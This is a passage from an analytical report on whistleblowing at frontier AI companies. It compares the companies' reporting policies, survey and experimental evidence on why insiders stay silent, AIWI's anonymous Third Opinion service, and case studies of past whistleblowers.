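That same week, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". This aim is closer to whistleblowing than a general warning is, because holding a company to a commitment requires someone to say when it has broken one. However, an employee who joins has not yet reported anything.

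Around the same time, the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic staff on frominside.ai. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, who still works at Google DeepMind, put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

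Palisade admits that its sample is not representative. According to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade approached people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something to say, and safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published twelve at the time of the report, so the other ten might change the findings. None of the twelve interviewees still worked at Anthropic. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon.

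Nanda and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the twelve interviewees, had also signed the "Right to Warn" letter. Adding up letter signatories and interviewees therefore overstates how many people have spoken out.

The sources who spoke to Mills in November described things that outsiders could not have known, such as how unreleased models behaved in internal tests. Some also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. These conversations come closer to disclosing hidden facts than any other public conduct in 2026. But the article names none of its more than two dozen sources, not all of whom worked at the companies. It also doesn't identify the tests or give their dates, so a regulator would struggle to investigate from the article alone. The companies replied in similarly general terms. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment, and an OpenAI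 spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements.

### General worries and specific facts

Many staff at frontier companies are clearly willing to voice a general worry alongside others or anonymously, and some will do so alone and by name. This doesn't show that they would disclose a specific fact.

A company can't easily punish one of 1,100 people for signing a letter. But if only four people know that the company skipped a test and a newspaper reports it, the company has four suspects. If the source is an evaluator, her colleagues may share her general fears and sign the same letters, but most of them can't confirm her story because they weren't there.

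Stating a general worry also reveals nothing confidential. Hubinger can estimate the risk of extinction without permission, but a test result belongs to his employer. Such estimates aren't unusual. SMARTmania reports that when the group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 10%. Some company leaders say much the same. When Hubinger warned in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", he was quoting an essay by Amodei, the head of his own company.

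An employee who has criticised the AI industry in public and kept her job may be less afraid to report a specific problem later, such as a skipped test. But she may also feel she has already done her part. The events of 2026 are too recent to show which reaction is more common.

Outsiders would also miss many specific disclosures. If the evaluator told the head of safety about the skipped tests and the company then ran them, nobody outside would hear of it. Korbak's warnings and the OpenAI executive's objection to a launch were both specific, and the public learned of them only after OpenAI dismissed the two employees. The lack of individual whistleblowers going public with documents is therefore not evidence that staff keep specific problems to themselves.

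### What people say they would do and what they do

Researchers on whistleblowing have long suspected that people overestimate how readily they would report wrongdoing. An experiment at VU University in Amsterdam, published as *To defy or not to defy* (2012), found an enormous gap. An experimenter told each student about an earlier study of sensory deprivation in which all the participants had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had carried on. He then asked the student to write an enthusiastic statement to persuade friends to join a new round of the study, without mentioning the harm, and left the room. The student could report him anonymously by putting a form for the university's research committee in a mailbox. (The sensory deprivation study was invented.)

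A separate group of students read a description of the situation and predicted what they would do.

| | Predicted (138 students) | Actual (149 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Complied and did not report | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refused but did not report | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported the experimenter | 64.5% | 9.4% |

Only fourteen students reported him. Nine of them had written the statement first and then complained anonymously, so people who go along with something openly may still report it if they can do so privately. The researchers found no significant personality differences between those who reported him and those who didn't.

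We can't assume this gap is the same size in AI companies. The students had about ten minutes to react to a strange situation, whereas an employee can think for weeks and talk to a friend or a lawyer. But the students also had far less to lose, since they were taking part for €7 or course credit and their careers didn't depend on the experimenter.

In 2017, Oelrich surveyed 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia. Almost one in five had suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current workplace, and he asked them whether they had reported it. He asked the rest to imagine such a case and rate how likely they would be to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

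The average answer in the imagined cases was 3.35. Oelrich scored a real report as 5 and a real failure to report as 1, and the real cases averaged 2.70, so a little over 42% of the people who had faced a real case reported it. The comparison isn't perfect, because people with a real case often had only a suspicion, while the others imagined that they had seen the crime. This difference in certainty may partly explain why intentions are higher, and a concern about an AI model can be even less certain than a suspicion of a real crime.

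Fear also seemed to matter more in real cases. Each extra point of fear on a five-point scale went with a drop in reporting of 0.32 points (about 8 percentage points) in real cases, but only 0.08 points in imagined ones. The difference nearly vanished when Oelrich used another statistical method and counted only the firmest answers about imagined cases. His measure of fear also covered doubts about whether the company would investigate properly and keep the person's identity confidential. And people who had kept quiet may have remembered more fear than they felt at the time, because it gave them a good reason for their silence.

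Other studies disagree about which influences people misjudge. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 26 samples covering 18,781 people and found that features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to what people intended to do than to what they did. This seems to conflict with Oelrich's finding that fear matters more in real cases. Oelrich points out that the 26 samples came from studies with different designs and that several factors lacked data for either intentions or actions. But his own study covered only fraud and corruption, so it doesn't settle the question for other kinds of wrongdoing.

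Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* reports that participants in research by Dungan, Young and Waytz expected organisational factors to matter much more than they appeared to, and were poor at predicting the importance of concern for others and loyalty. However, Oelrich found that organisational measures such as training and a code of conduct were associated with more reporting in both real and imagined cases.

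There is good evidence that people report concerns less often than they say they would, but much less agreement on why. If a survey asked AI staff whether they would use an independent channel, the answers would probably overstate how many would do so, and nobody knows by how much. It would be better to ask whether they have ever noticed something they thought was dangerous, whom they told, and what they left out. Movchan's survey does ask about past conduct, but only about conduct in meetings.

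## Knowing what to report and where to report it

An employee may stay silent about a safety concern because she is afraid, does not know where to report it, or is not sure it is a real problem. Telling her where to report should be easy, because the company already has that information. Helping her decide whether the problem is real is harder, because the facts that would settle her doubts are often confidential.

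### What staff know about the routes

More than half of the respondents to AIWI's 2025 survey did not know about an internal policy that their company claimed to have. One respondent said they were not well informed about the procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly." The discomfort may be the bigger obstacle, because employees can look up information they lack, but asking HR how whistleblowing works reveals that they are thinking about it. If managers also find out who has taken the training, as one former insider claimed, even learning the rules carries some risk.

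AIWI also interviewed current and former employees and contractors, and reports, without giving a number, that "a large share" of them did not know or understand their company's reporting system. It says the problem isn't unique to AI, and cites research by NAVEX, a provider of corporate reporting systems, which found that employees are often unaware that such channels exist. AI companies may therefore be no worse at this than other employers.

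Some insiders also have mistaken beliefs about outside help. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of organisations that support whistleblowers, includes replies to several of these beliefs. Some people think nobody can help unless a law covers their particular AI risk. Others think that asking for help commits them to disclosing something. AIWI often hears, even from people already filing disclosures, that a journalist or a lawyer is their only option.

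The evidence about government channels is thinner and comes mainly from one survey respondent, mentioned earlier, who thought that going to the government would have broken his or her confidentiality agreements. In its Raising Concerns Policy, revised in January, OpenAI (2026) now tells its staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not notify the company first. Its examples include the SEC, Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline. In announcing the revision, OpenAI (2026) added that staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except where they have a right to make protected disclosures (those for which an employer can't legally punish them). An employee who forgets that exception could easily conclude, as the respondent did, that going to the government would break a confidentiality agreement.

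Staff may know more today than they did in 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 requires an annual notice to employees about their rights under the act, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). In November 2025, the EU launched a tool for insiders to securely report concerns about AI companies, as Transformer reported. But staff also need to learn about the new tool, and AIWI has published no survey results from after either change.

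### What the companies have published

AIWI grades AI companies on three levels as part of Publish Your Policies, a campaign on whistleblowing policies that it launched in July 2025. A company at Level 0 says it has a policy and gives a contact address. At Level 1, the company publishes the policy, including who is protected, what they can report and how the company investigates. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports and the share of whistleblowers who later left the company. AIWI wants every company to reach at least Level 1. The grades measure only openness, so a company could reach Level 2 even if its figures showed that it treats whistleblowers badly.

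In January 2026, AIWI counted OpenAI and Anthropic as having published a policy, but not xAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. (Anthropic is still marked "No" in the campaign's table, which is probably out of date.) No major AI company had reached Level 2.

If the evaluator who knows about the skipped tests looked up her company's policy, what she found would depend a great deal on which company she worked for.

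At OpenAI, her case would closely match the company's first example of an "AI Safety Concern", noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework. This public document sets out how OpenAI tests models for severe dangers. Other examples include gaps in launch processes and emerging risks from new capabilities, none of which has to be illegal. OpenAI also has a separate category for misconduct, which includes intentional violations of its safety policies. The skipped tests might belong in either category, depending on whether someone skipped them on purpose, which she may not know. The category matters because OpenAI investigates misconduct formally but only reviews safety concerns. She can still report without choosing correctly, since the compliance team and the anonymous Integrity Line accept both.

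OpenAI's policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union, so an evaluator who resigned in San Francisco and then decided to report would fall outside its main scope. OpenAI asks contractors to take concerns about misconduct to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

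The whistleblowing policy Anthropic published in December 2025 covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that illegal conduct and other misconduct fall under separate policies, which were not yet public. The evaluator could use the published policy if the Responsible Scaling Policy required the tests, but she would need one of the other policies if Anthropic had promised them only in an interview. The published policy also covers less whenever Anthropic removes a promise from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic wrote it for employees and board members, though research partners and outside evaluators seem to be able to use the channel too. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two further routes for staff: an alert system for emergencies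 involving harmful use of its services, and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

When a company hasn't published its whistleblowing policy, the best evidence of what the policy covers is the company's own description. In its 2025 questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute asked companies which of five kinds of concern their policies explicitly covered: illegal conduct, breaches of the company's public safety framework, credible safety concerns that may not break any policy, pressure to compromise on safety, and misleading statements to outsiders about what the company's AI can do. Google DeepMind and Anthropic ticked all five, OpenAI ticked all but misleading statements, and xAI ticked only illegal conduct.

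An evaluator at xAI would therefore have to work out whether skipping the tests was illegal before she knew whether the policy covered her concern. She would need a lawyer to answer that legal question, but the policy is supposed to help people who don't yet have one.

| Company | Public policy | Whom it covers | Broken safety commitments | Dangerous but legal conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, revised January 2026 | Staff and contractors; former staff only in the EU | Yes | Yes |
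| Anthropic | Partly, since December 2025 | Employees and board members; apparently some research partners | Yes | Yes, by its own account |
| Google DeepMind | Only Google's code of conduct | Employees and contractors, under the code | Yes, by its own account | Yes, by its own account |
| Meta | Only a code of conduct | Employees, under the code | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | No | Employees, by its own account | Not by its own account | Not by its own account |

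The entries for the last three companies date from 2025 or early 2026 and may have changed since. Entries that rest on a company's "own account" are also very uncertain, because outsiders can't check a ticked box against a document they haven't seen. According to AIWI, Google ranked among the bottom three in an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, so its five ticks deserve some caution.

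Google and the Future of Life Institute also disagree about what counts as a public whistleblowing policy. Google counted its code of conduct as one, but in its November 2025 transparency indicator, the institute recorded Google DeepMind as having none. The institute has the stronger case, because the code tells employees where they can raise concerns and forbids retaliation but leaves the details to internal policies that Google has not published. Meta's code similarly refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that the institute could not find publicly.

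AIWI lists the institute as a supporter of the campaign to publish the policies, so the institute is not a neutral judge. Its lack of neutrality matters less here than it would for a grade on quality, because anyone can check whether a document is online.

### Why companies keep their policies private

The companies have said very little about why they have not published their whistleblowing policies. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its policy "only applies to xAI employees". Before Anthropic published its policy, it said it expected to share more soon. The Future of Life Institute had already urged Anthropic to match OpenAI's openness in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). Meta has given no public explanation, and neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, replied when Transformer asked whether they were willing to publish.

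xAI's answer explains why outsiders may not need the policy, but not why seeing it would do any harm. Employees would benefit most from publication. They could read the policy on their own phones without leaving a trace in the company's systems, which would help the respondent who felt uncomfortable asking. Job applicants could compare employers, and former staff could check whether they were still covered. AIWI argues that these documents contain no trade secrets, and it points out that companies such as ASML and Heineken publish theirs.

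Companies may have reasons for not publishing their whistleblowing policies that they don't want to state, such as that critics could attack a public policy and lawyers could quote it. After OpenAI published its three-page policy in 2024, AIWI and a group of experts sent the company 13 recommendations. By AIWI's count, the 13-page version from 2026 at least partly addresses eight of them. This seems to show that publishing a policy can help improve it, although OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations.

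It is less clear that publication makes staff more aware of a policy. OpenAI's policy had been public for months when AIWI ran its 2025 survey, so AIWI could have checked whether OpenAI's staff knew more about their policy than staff elsewhere. AIWI has released no such comparison and says it will not compare companies in its 2026 survey either. Regular reminders to all staff would probably do more for awareness, because they would also reach people who never think to look for the policy.

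### Judging the concern itself

Knowing where to report a concern is of little use to staff who can't tell whether they have anything to report. Labenz said on The Cognitive Revolution that roughly half of the respondents to AIWI's 2025 survey weren't confident they could judge whether an observation was a serious cause for concern. This figure has the same weaknesses as the survey's other percentages, but such doubts are probably not rare.

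Research elsewhere seems to show the opposite. In the interviews described in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, engineers in technology, finance and other industries could readily identify risks in the systems they built, but lacked the authority and support to act. But their examples included inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, which an engineer can often see in the product itself. At a frontier company, whether something is dangerous may depend on what another team has already done about it.

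Suppose a researcher finds that a new model gives unusually good advice on breaking into computer networks. She may not know whether the security team has built a filter that blocks such answers, whether the safety lead has seen the same result and delayed the launch, or whether the test was faulty. If any of these is true, her finding could be routine rather than alarming. But three different teams may have the answers, and all three might be barred from telling her.

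OpenAI acknowledges part of this difficulty in its policy, where it calls evaluating and resolving safety concerns "a high context endeavor" and recommends raising them through normal discussion first. That is sensible advice when the discussion is open, but when it isn't, an employee can't simply look for the context herself. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include improper access to its systems, bypassing access controls and taking documents out of its IT system, although it makes an exception for taking documents where the law protects this. A researcher who opened a restricted folder to check whether her worry was justified could herself be reported for misconduct.

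She can't ask a knowledgeable friend at another organisation either, because unauthorised disclosure to third parties is on the same list. So if her worry is only half-formed, reporting it may be the safest way to get the information she needs to decide whether to report it.

### How Third Opinion works

People in this position can turn to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, which works as follows:

1. The insider writes a question that contains no confidential information and nothing that points to her or her employer. She sends it through a form that opens only over Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from.
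2. The form gives her login details. AIWI stores no email address and so can't notify her of a reply, which means she has to keep checking.
3. AIWI helps her refine the question in an anonymous call, with her camera off. She has to say what type of organisation she works for, so that AIWI can find independent experts, but she doesn't have to name it.
4. She and AIWI choose the experts together. AIWI recruits them for each question. She can suggest people, and she can refuse to have the question go to anyone whose identity she doesn't know. The experts see it only after they agree to keep it confidential.
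5. AIWI passes the answers back through the same tool, along with any follow-up questions. This can take several weeks.
6. She can stop there, or AIWI can refer her to an organisation that supports whistleblowers, where legal privilege protects what she says. AIWI deletes the exchange after 21 days of inactivity.

The third step is the most important. AIWI illustrates it with an invented employee called Tom, whose company doesn't publish the results of its model evaluations. Tom first asks whether his lab should publish them. AIWI helps him turn this into a question about when any lab should or should not publish such results, and what leading labs have done in public. The new question reveals less about Tom's company and is easier to answer well, because the experts no longer have to guess at his circumstances. Tom then applies the answer to facts that only he knows.

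AIWI suggests further precautions, such as using a public network the insider rarely uses, and rewriting the question with an AI model that runs on her own computer so that nobody recognises her writing style. These precautions are sensible, but someone with a vague worry may decide that asking isn't worth the trouble.

AIWI doesn't say on the service's page how many people have used it or whether the answers helped them, so the case for the service depends on its design.

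### A result missing from a safety report

An engineer at an AI company helps test whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks, and the model does worryingly well. When the company publishes its safety report on the model two weeks later, the report doesn't include this result.

The company may have hidden the result to protect the launch. Or perhaps the engineer tested an early version of the model and the final one did much worse. Perhaps a colleague found an error in the test, or the company gave the details to a government agency instead of publishing them because they would help attackers. The result may even be in the report, averaged with others so that she doesn't recognise it.

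She can't ask the experts, "Our model scored 70% on this test, so why isn't it in Tuesday's report?" The score is confidential, and "Tuesday's report" identifies the company. She could instead ask:

- When is it acceptable for a developer to leave the result of a dangerous-capability test out of a public safety report?
- If a developer withholds a result for security reasons, what should it still tell readers?
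- What have leading developers said in public about results they left out?
- How worrying would it be if a report covered only the final version of a model, when an earlier version had done much better on a dangerous task?

An expert might answer that early and final versions often differ, and that the omission matters mainly if nobody repeated the test on the final one. She would then know to check whether anyone had. Or the expert might say that a responsible developer would at least mention the test, in which case the report looks bad even under most of the innocent explanations. If the experts find nothing unusual in such omissions, she may be able to drop the matter without having taken an unfounded concern to a regulator or a newspaper.

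But the experts can only tell her what would be wrong if certain facts were true. They can't tell her whether someone repeated the test, why the result is missing, or whether her managers already know. Those facts are inside the company, and she can't learn them by asking the experts a question stripped of confidential details.

She also has to decide how much detail to give, because detail improves the answer but makes her easier to identify. AIWI asks insiders to be as specific as possible, but also to imagine a well-informed colleague reading the question and trying to work out who sent it. Suppose 2,000 people in the industry could plausibly ask about results missing from safety reports. If she mentions cyberattacks, perhaps 200 remain, and if she adds that the early version did much better than the final one, there may be ten. That last detail would also improve the answer the most.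 AIWI's terms forbid the experts to share the question, but an expert in a small field could still guess where it came from.

The process can also be too slow. Several weeks may be fine for a question about company policy, but a company can launch a model in days. AIWI says it can try to move faster, but it doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. Some of the people best able to judge a frontier model work at the company that built it, so they don't meet the requirement that experts be independent.

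The engineer has to get the missing facts from inside the company. The obvious step is to ask a colleague why the result isn't in the report, and in a healthy team this would probably settle the matter quickly. But if the answer is evasive and she later files an anonymous report, her colleague will remember who asked. She might therefore do better to ask through an anonymous channel first, if it allows two-way communication, as OpenAI's does. Even then, a question about this test could only come from the few people who knew the result.

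She would also need to find out whether the company treats her concern as reportable. Of the five kinds of concern in the institute's questionnaire, hers best fits misleading statements to outsiders, the one kind OpenAI did not tick in 2025. OpenAI's revised policy also leaves it out of its examples of safety concerns, but the company says that its list of misconduct is not exhaustive and that staff who are unsure should report anyway.

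Other staff may have the missing information. Psst, a nonprofit in AIWI's directory, runs an encrypted system that matches similar reports from people who don't know about each other. If the colleague who repeated the test, or the one who was ordered not to, had also left a report there, the two reports together could show what neither shows alone. This only works if a second person has come forward, which is unlikely when only a few people know about the test.

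If she is still worried, she can take up the referral to a support organisation. Several in AIWI's directory are free, and some work mainly on technology cases. AIWI warns that its own conversations with insiders about which organisation to choose are not legally privileged, so they could come out in a later court case. A conversation with a lawyer is privileged, so the engineer can finally describe the test, the score and the report.

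The engineer can tell the lawyer the facts, but the lawyer may not be able to tell whether the score is alarming. The experts could judge that, but she wasn't allowed to share the score with them. At this stage, AIWI offers to introduce the experts to the support organisation, where the law permits. But it also says that most insiders seek support far too late, and elsewhere it advises them to see a lawyer before they escalate a serious concern inside the company. For the engineer, that means finding a lawyer while she waits for the experts' answers, before she asks anyone at work about the missing result.

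## Expecting the company to act on a report

Insiders may stay silent because they think reporting would achieve nothing, or because they fear the consequences for themselves. Researchers don't always separate these two reasons. Oelrich's measure of fear, for instance, included doubts about whether the company would investigate properly.

Anonymity and legal protection help employees who are afraid to report, but they don't make the company act. An employee who expects her managers to ignore her needs to know that someone competent will look into her report, has the power to act on it, and will tell her the result. Anonymity can make this harder. If the evaluator who knows about the skipped tests reports anonymously through a channel that doesn't allow replies, the investigator can't ask her which tests she means or tell her what happened.

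Suppose she would accept a 10% risk of losing her job if her report were certain to get the tests run. If she thinks there is only a 1 in 20 chance that the company will act, and she weighs the odds consistently, she will accept a risk of only

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005,

or half a percent. If her actual risk is 4%, a new law that cuts it to 1% won't persuade her to report. Raising the chance of action to 1 in 2 would, because she would then accept a risk of 5%. Real people are less calculating than this, and some report because they couldn't live with having said nothing. But for anyone who does weigh the odds, protection is worth little while the report seems pointless.

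### A report's path through the company

OpenAI has published a fairly full account of how it handles reports, so suppose the evaluator works there. She can report to her manager, HR, Compliance or Legal, or use the anonymous Integrity Line. AIWI notes that since January 2026 OpenAI has promised to acknowledge reports within two business days and send an update within 30 days. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI had said it set no specific timelines.

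Where her report goes next depends on how OpenAI classifies it. OpenAI says its Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle possible breaches of law or policy and may share certain issues with the board's Audit Committee. If OpenAI treats the skipped tests as an AI safety concern, subject-matter experts and senior leadership review the report, and it may reach the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI could not tell whether the experts come from inside or outside the company.

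Several of these people have other duties that may conflict with handling her report fairly. The legal team's client is the company. If the evaluator says OpenAI misled the public about its tests, the lawyers who read her report may later have to defend OpenAI against that accusation. Transformer pointed out this conflict in OpenAI's earlier policy. The lawyers may still want the company to act on the report, since a company that ignored a written warning looks worse in court than one that acted on it. But they might correct the misleading statement and leave the tests undone, which would reduce the company's liability without reducing the danger.

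The security team has a different conflict, because it also looks for leaks. According to AIWI, anonymous insiders said in February 2026 that the team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and had used it to identify which employees had access to information in leaked news stories. The evaluator might hesitate to give her report to the same team. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) forbade staff to seek out the identity of anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously, and in the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) the company promises to involve only people "with a legitimate need to know". These rules are sensible, but she can't check whether the company follows them.

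The technical experts who review a report may be too close to the model it concerns. In the company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic said it had AI experts within its whistleblowing function, while OpenAI and Meta said their investigators could consult internal AI experts under confidentiality safeguards. If an evaluator reports that a test was skipped, the internal expert may well be the person who should have run it, or someone who sits near the evaluator and can guess who complained. An outside expert is less likely to pose either problem, but the company would have to share confidential results with them.

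If the investigators confirm her story, someone still has to decide whether to delay the launch. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on the risks of new models. It could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a launch without the executives' agreement. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for independent checks of this kind in the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. A company may have an auditor that its framework doesn't mention, but an employee will often find no clear answer about who could act on her report.

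The company may also act too late. Insiders said in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of its flagship models from months to days. On that schedule, if an update takes 30 days, which is reasonable for a complaint about expenses, a model could launch before the evaluator hears anything beyond an acknowledgement. The monthly updates that California's act requires for some reports would be no faster.

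An evaluator who reports missing tests may not learn that the company acted on her report. It may discipline someone confidentially, or add the tests to the next launch without announcing it. If nobody tells her, she will probably conclude that reporting is pointless and warn her friends not to bother.

She also needs an explanation if the company decides against her. Perhaps the team skipped the tests because a better test had replaced them. An investigator who told her so might well convince her, but if she hears only that the case is closed, she can't tell whether anyone took her seriously. In 2026 Anthropic made it easier to ask such questions early by introducing a way for staff to ask informally about possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

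### When the report is about an executive

If a senior executive ordered the team to skip the tests, many of the people who would normally receive the evaluator's report may work for that executive. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all told the institute that their investigators could open cases on their own, including against senior management, and hire outside experts without approval. This was the strongest answer available, but outsiders can't easily check it. In its 2026 index, the institute scored the companies on evidence that an independent person or department receives reports. Google got 8 points out of 10, Anthropic 5, and OpenAI and xAI 3 each.

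xAI listed managers, the legal department, HR and government authorities as recipients, but no board member. Unless she went to the government, an xAI employee with a complaint about a top executive would have to take it to people who probably work under that executive.

Meta told the institute that it was developing a protocol under which all reports of AI risks would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. These recipients can presumably act quickly, which helps address the worry that the company will do nothing about a report. But the protocol would need an exception for reports about the Chief AI Officer.

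The institute gave OpenAI and Google full marks for having a separate channel for reports about executives or board members, and Anthropic, Meta and xAI no marks. The usual solution is a board committee, but that isn't wholly independent either, since the directors may have approved the launch schedule that led the executive to skip the tests.

### What the policy scores measure

These marks come from the institute's analysis of whistleblowing policies, which uses 29 criteria in five groups: reporting channels, protection of whistleblowers, investigation, oversight of the whistleblowing system, and provisions specific to AI safety. The institute took most of the criteria from an international standard (ISO 37002), guidelines by the International Chamber of Commerce, and the EU's whistleblowing directive. It scores each criterion from 0 to 10, and the overall score is the average of the five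 group scores.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Investigation, winter 2025 | Investigation, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 1 | 3 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 2 | 6 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 1 | 2 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The companies do much better at opening channels than at handling the reports they receive. Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 8 for their channels in July 2026, but for investigation Anthropic scored only 3 and OpenAI scored 6, in large part because of its new deadlines. Only Google earned any points for letting staff appeal against the outcome of an investigation.

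Some of the improvement since the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition probably comes from better information rather than better policies. The institute gives zero points where it finds no information, so a company can raise its score by answering questions. Meta did not answer the whistleblowing questions in 2025 but did in 2026, and its score more than doubled. Its mark for AI safety provisions rose from 0 to 8, although it said it was still developing its protocol for reporting AI risks.

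A company's score can change without any change in its policy. Google told the institute in 2026 that nothing had changed since the previous year, yet its overall score rose by 0.7. The institute also cut Google, OpenAI and Meta from 10 to 0 on whether staff can report anonymously and still talk with the investigator. OpenAI still accepts anonymous reports, so stricter grading seems a likelier explanation than three companies abandoning the feature at once. Because scores can shift this much, Anthropic's lead of 0.3 over OpenAI is almost no evidence that the evaluator's report would fare better at Anthropic.

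A good policy doesn't guarantee good treatment either. The institute calls Meta's policy scores "reasonable but undermined" by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. Every company scored zero for regularly measuring whether its system works, for example by tracking the outcomes of reports and asking whistleblowers if they were satisfied. The scores are most useful for finding gaps, such as a missing deadline, that an employee can ask about before she reports.

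### Thirty known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what happened to people who did report. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri spent 90 to 180 minutes on a typical case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and the motives. He marked a field as unclear where the evidence was thin. Many results are therefore ranges, where the lower figure counts only the clear cases and the upper figure adds all the unclear ones.

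| Possible deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Social pressure | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |

Doubt that anyone would act was therefore present in 40% to 83% of cases, and fear of retaliation in 43% to 83%. If we leave out the unclear cases, each was present in a little over 70% of the rest. Doubt seems to have been about as common as fear, though the figures for doubt include doubts about outside recipients as well as employers.

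However, all 30 people reported anyway. Lists of notable whistleblowers don't include people who stayed silent because they thought reporting was pointless. The study therefore shows that people who reported often had to overcome such doubts, but not how many others the doubts stopped. Beri and Baker also found that at least 87% of the whistleblowers had moral motives, which may explain why poor odds did not deter them.

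Half of the famous whistleblowers in the sample first reported to someone inside the organisation and half to someone outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. People probably do turn to more independent recipients when their employers fail to act, but the size of this shift among ordinary reports is unknown. An employee whose employer fixes the problem after the first report is unlikely to become famous, so a sample of famous cases would show some shift towards outside recipients anyway. Beri and Baker point out that a British study without this bias found the same pattern.

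Only four of the 30 (13%) sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the low share mostly reflects how they found their cases, because a named whistleblower makes a better news story. They also suspect that distress kept some people from considering anonymity.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment (27–37%) or unjust dismissal (20–30%). Reporting hurt the careers of 43% to 57%, helped those of 17% to 30%, and had little or no effect on the rest. An AI employee who files an internal report doesn't face these same odds, because retaliation is part of what makes a case notable.

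All of the cases also predate ChatGPT, and over 40% come from government. Koch gave the researchers feedback, so the study is not entirely independent of AIWI's work.

### AIWI's 22 cases

AIWI's own collection of cases is closer to frontier AI. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. Six of these have named whistleblowers: Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, Frances Haugen of Facebook, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru of Google, Lukasz Krupski of Tesla, and Shane Jones of Microsoft. In the other 16, insiders spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026.

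AIWI found that all six named whistleblowers tried internal channels before going outside the company. Poulson spent about a month asking for answers inside Google about Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine the company was secretly building for China, and then resigned. A manager's support is not much use if someone more senior can overrule it. Gebru's manager approved her research on AI risks, but more senior executives then blocked its publication.

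According to AIWI, some change at the company followed in all six cases, which suggests that reporting outside the company can have an effect. But AIWI counts even small changes. After Jones took his concerns about violent and sexualised images from Microsoft's image generator to a US regulator and the Senate, Microsoft updated some safety features but never took the product off the market. People also tend to remember the cases that had an effect, so a collection of well-known cases will contain few failures. Only Kokotajlo worked for a company whose main business is frontier AI.

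The evidence that internal channels failed first is much weaker for the anonymous cases, eleven of which concern OpenAI or xAI. AIWI says that in each of them the internal channels did not exist for the concern, were inadequate, or were part of the problem, but that could be true even if nobody had tried to use them. According to AIWI, xAI's safety team did raise concerns internally about exposure to child sexual abuse material, and the company did not act on them. But AIWI's summary of the shortened safety tests at OpenAI mentions no internal report. AIWI worked from public sources and did not ask any of the companies for their side.

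A journalist writing in Transformer has a similar impression from working with whistleblowers. He says they usually raise a concern informally more than once, and almost all have tried and failed to use an official channel before approaching the media. But he would rarely meet people whose employers listened, so his impression may not reflect how often official channels work.

### Reports that leave no public trace

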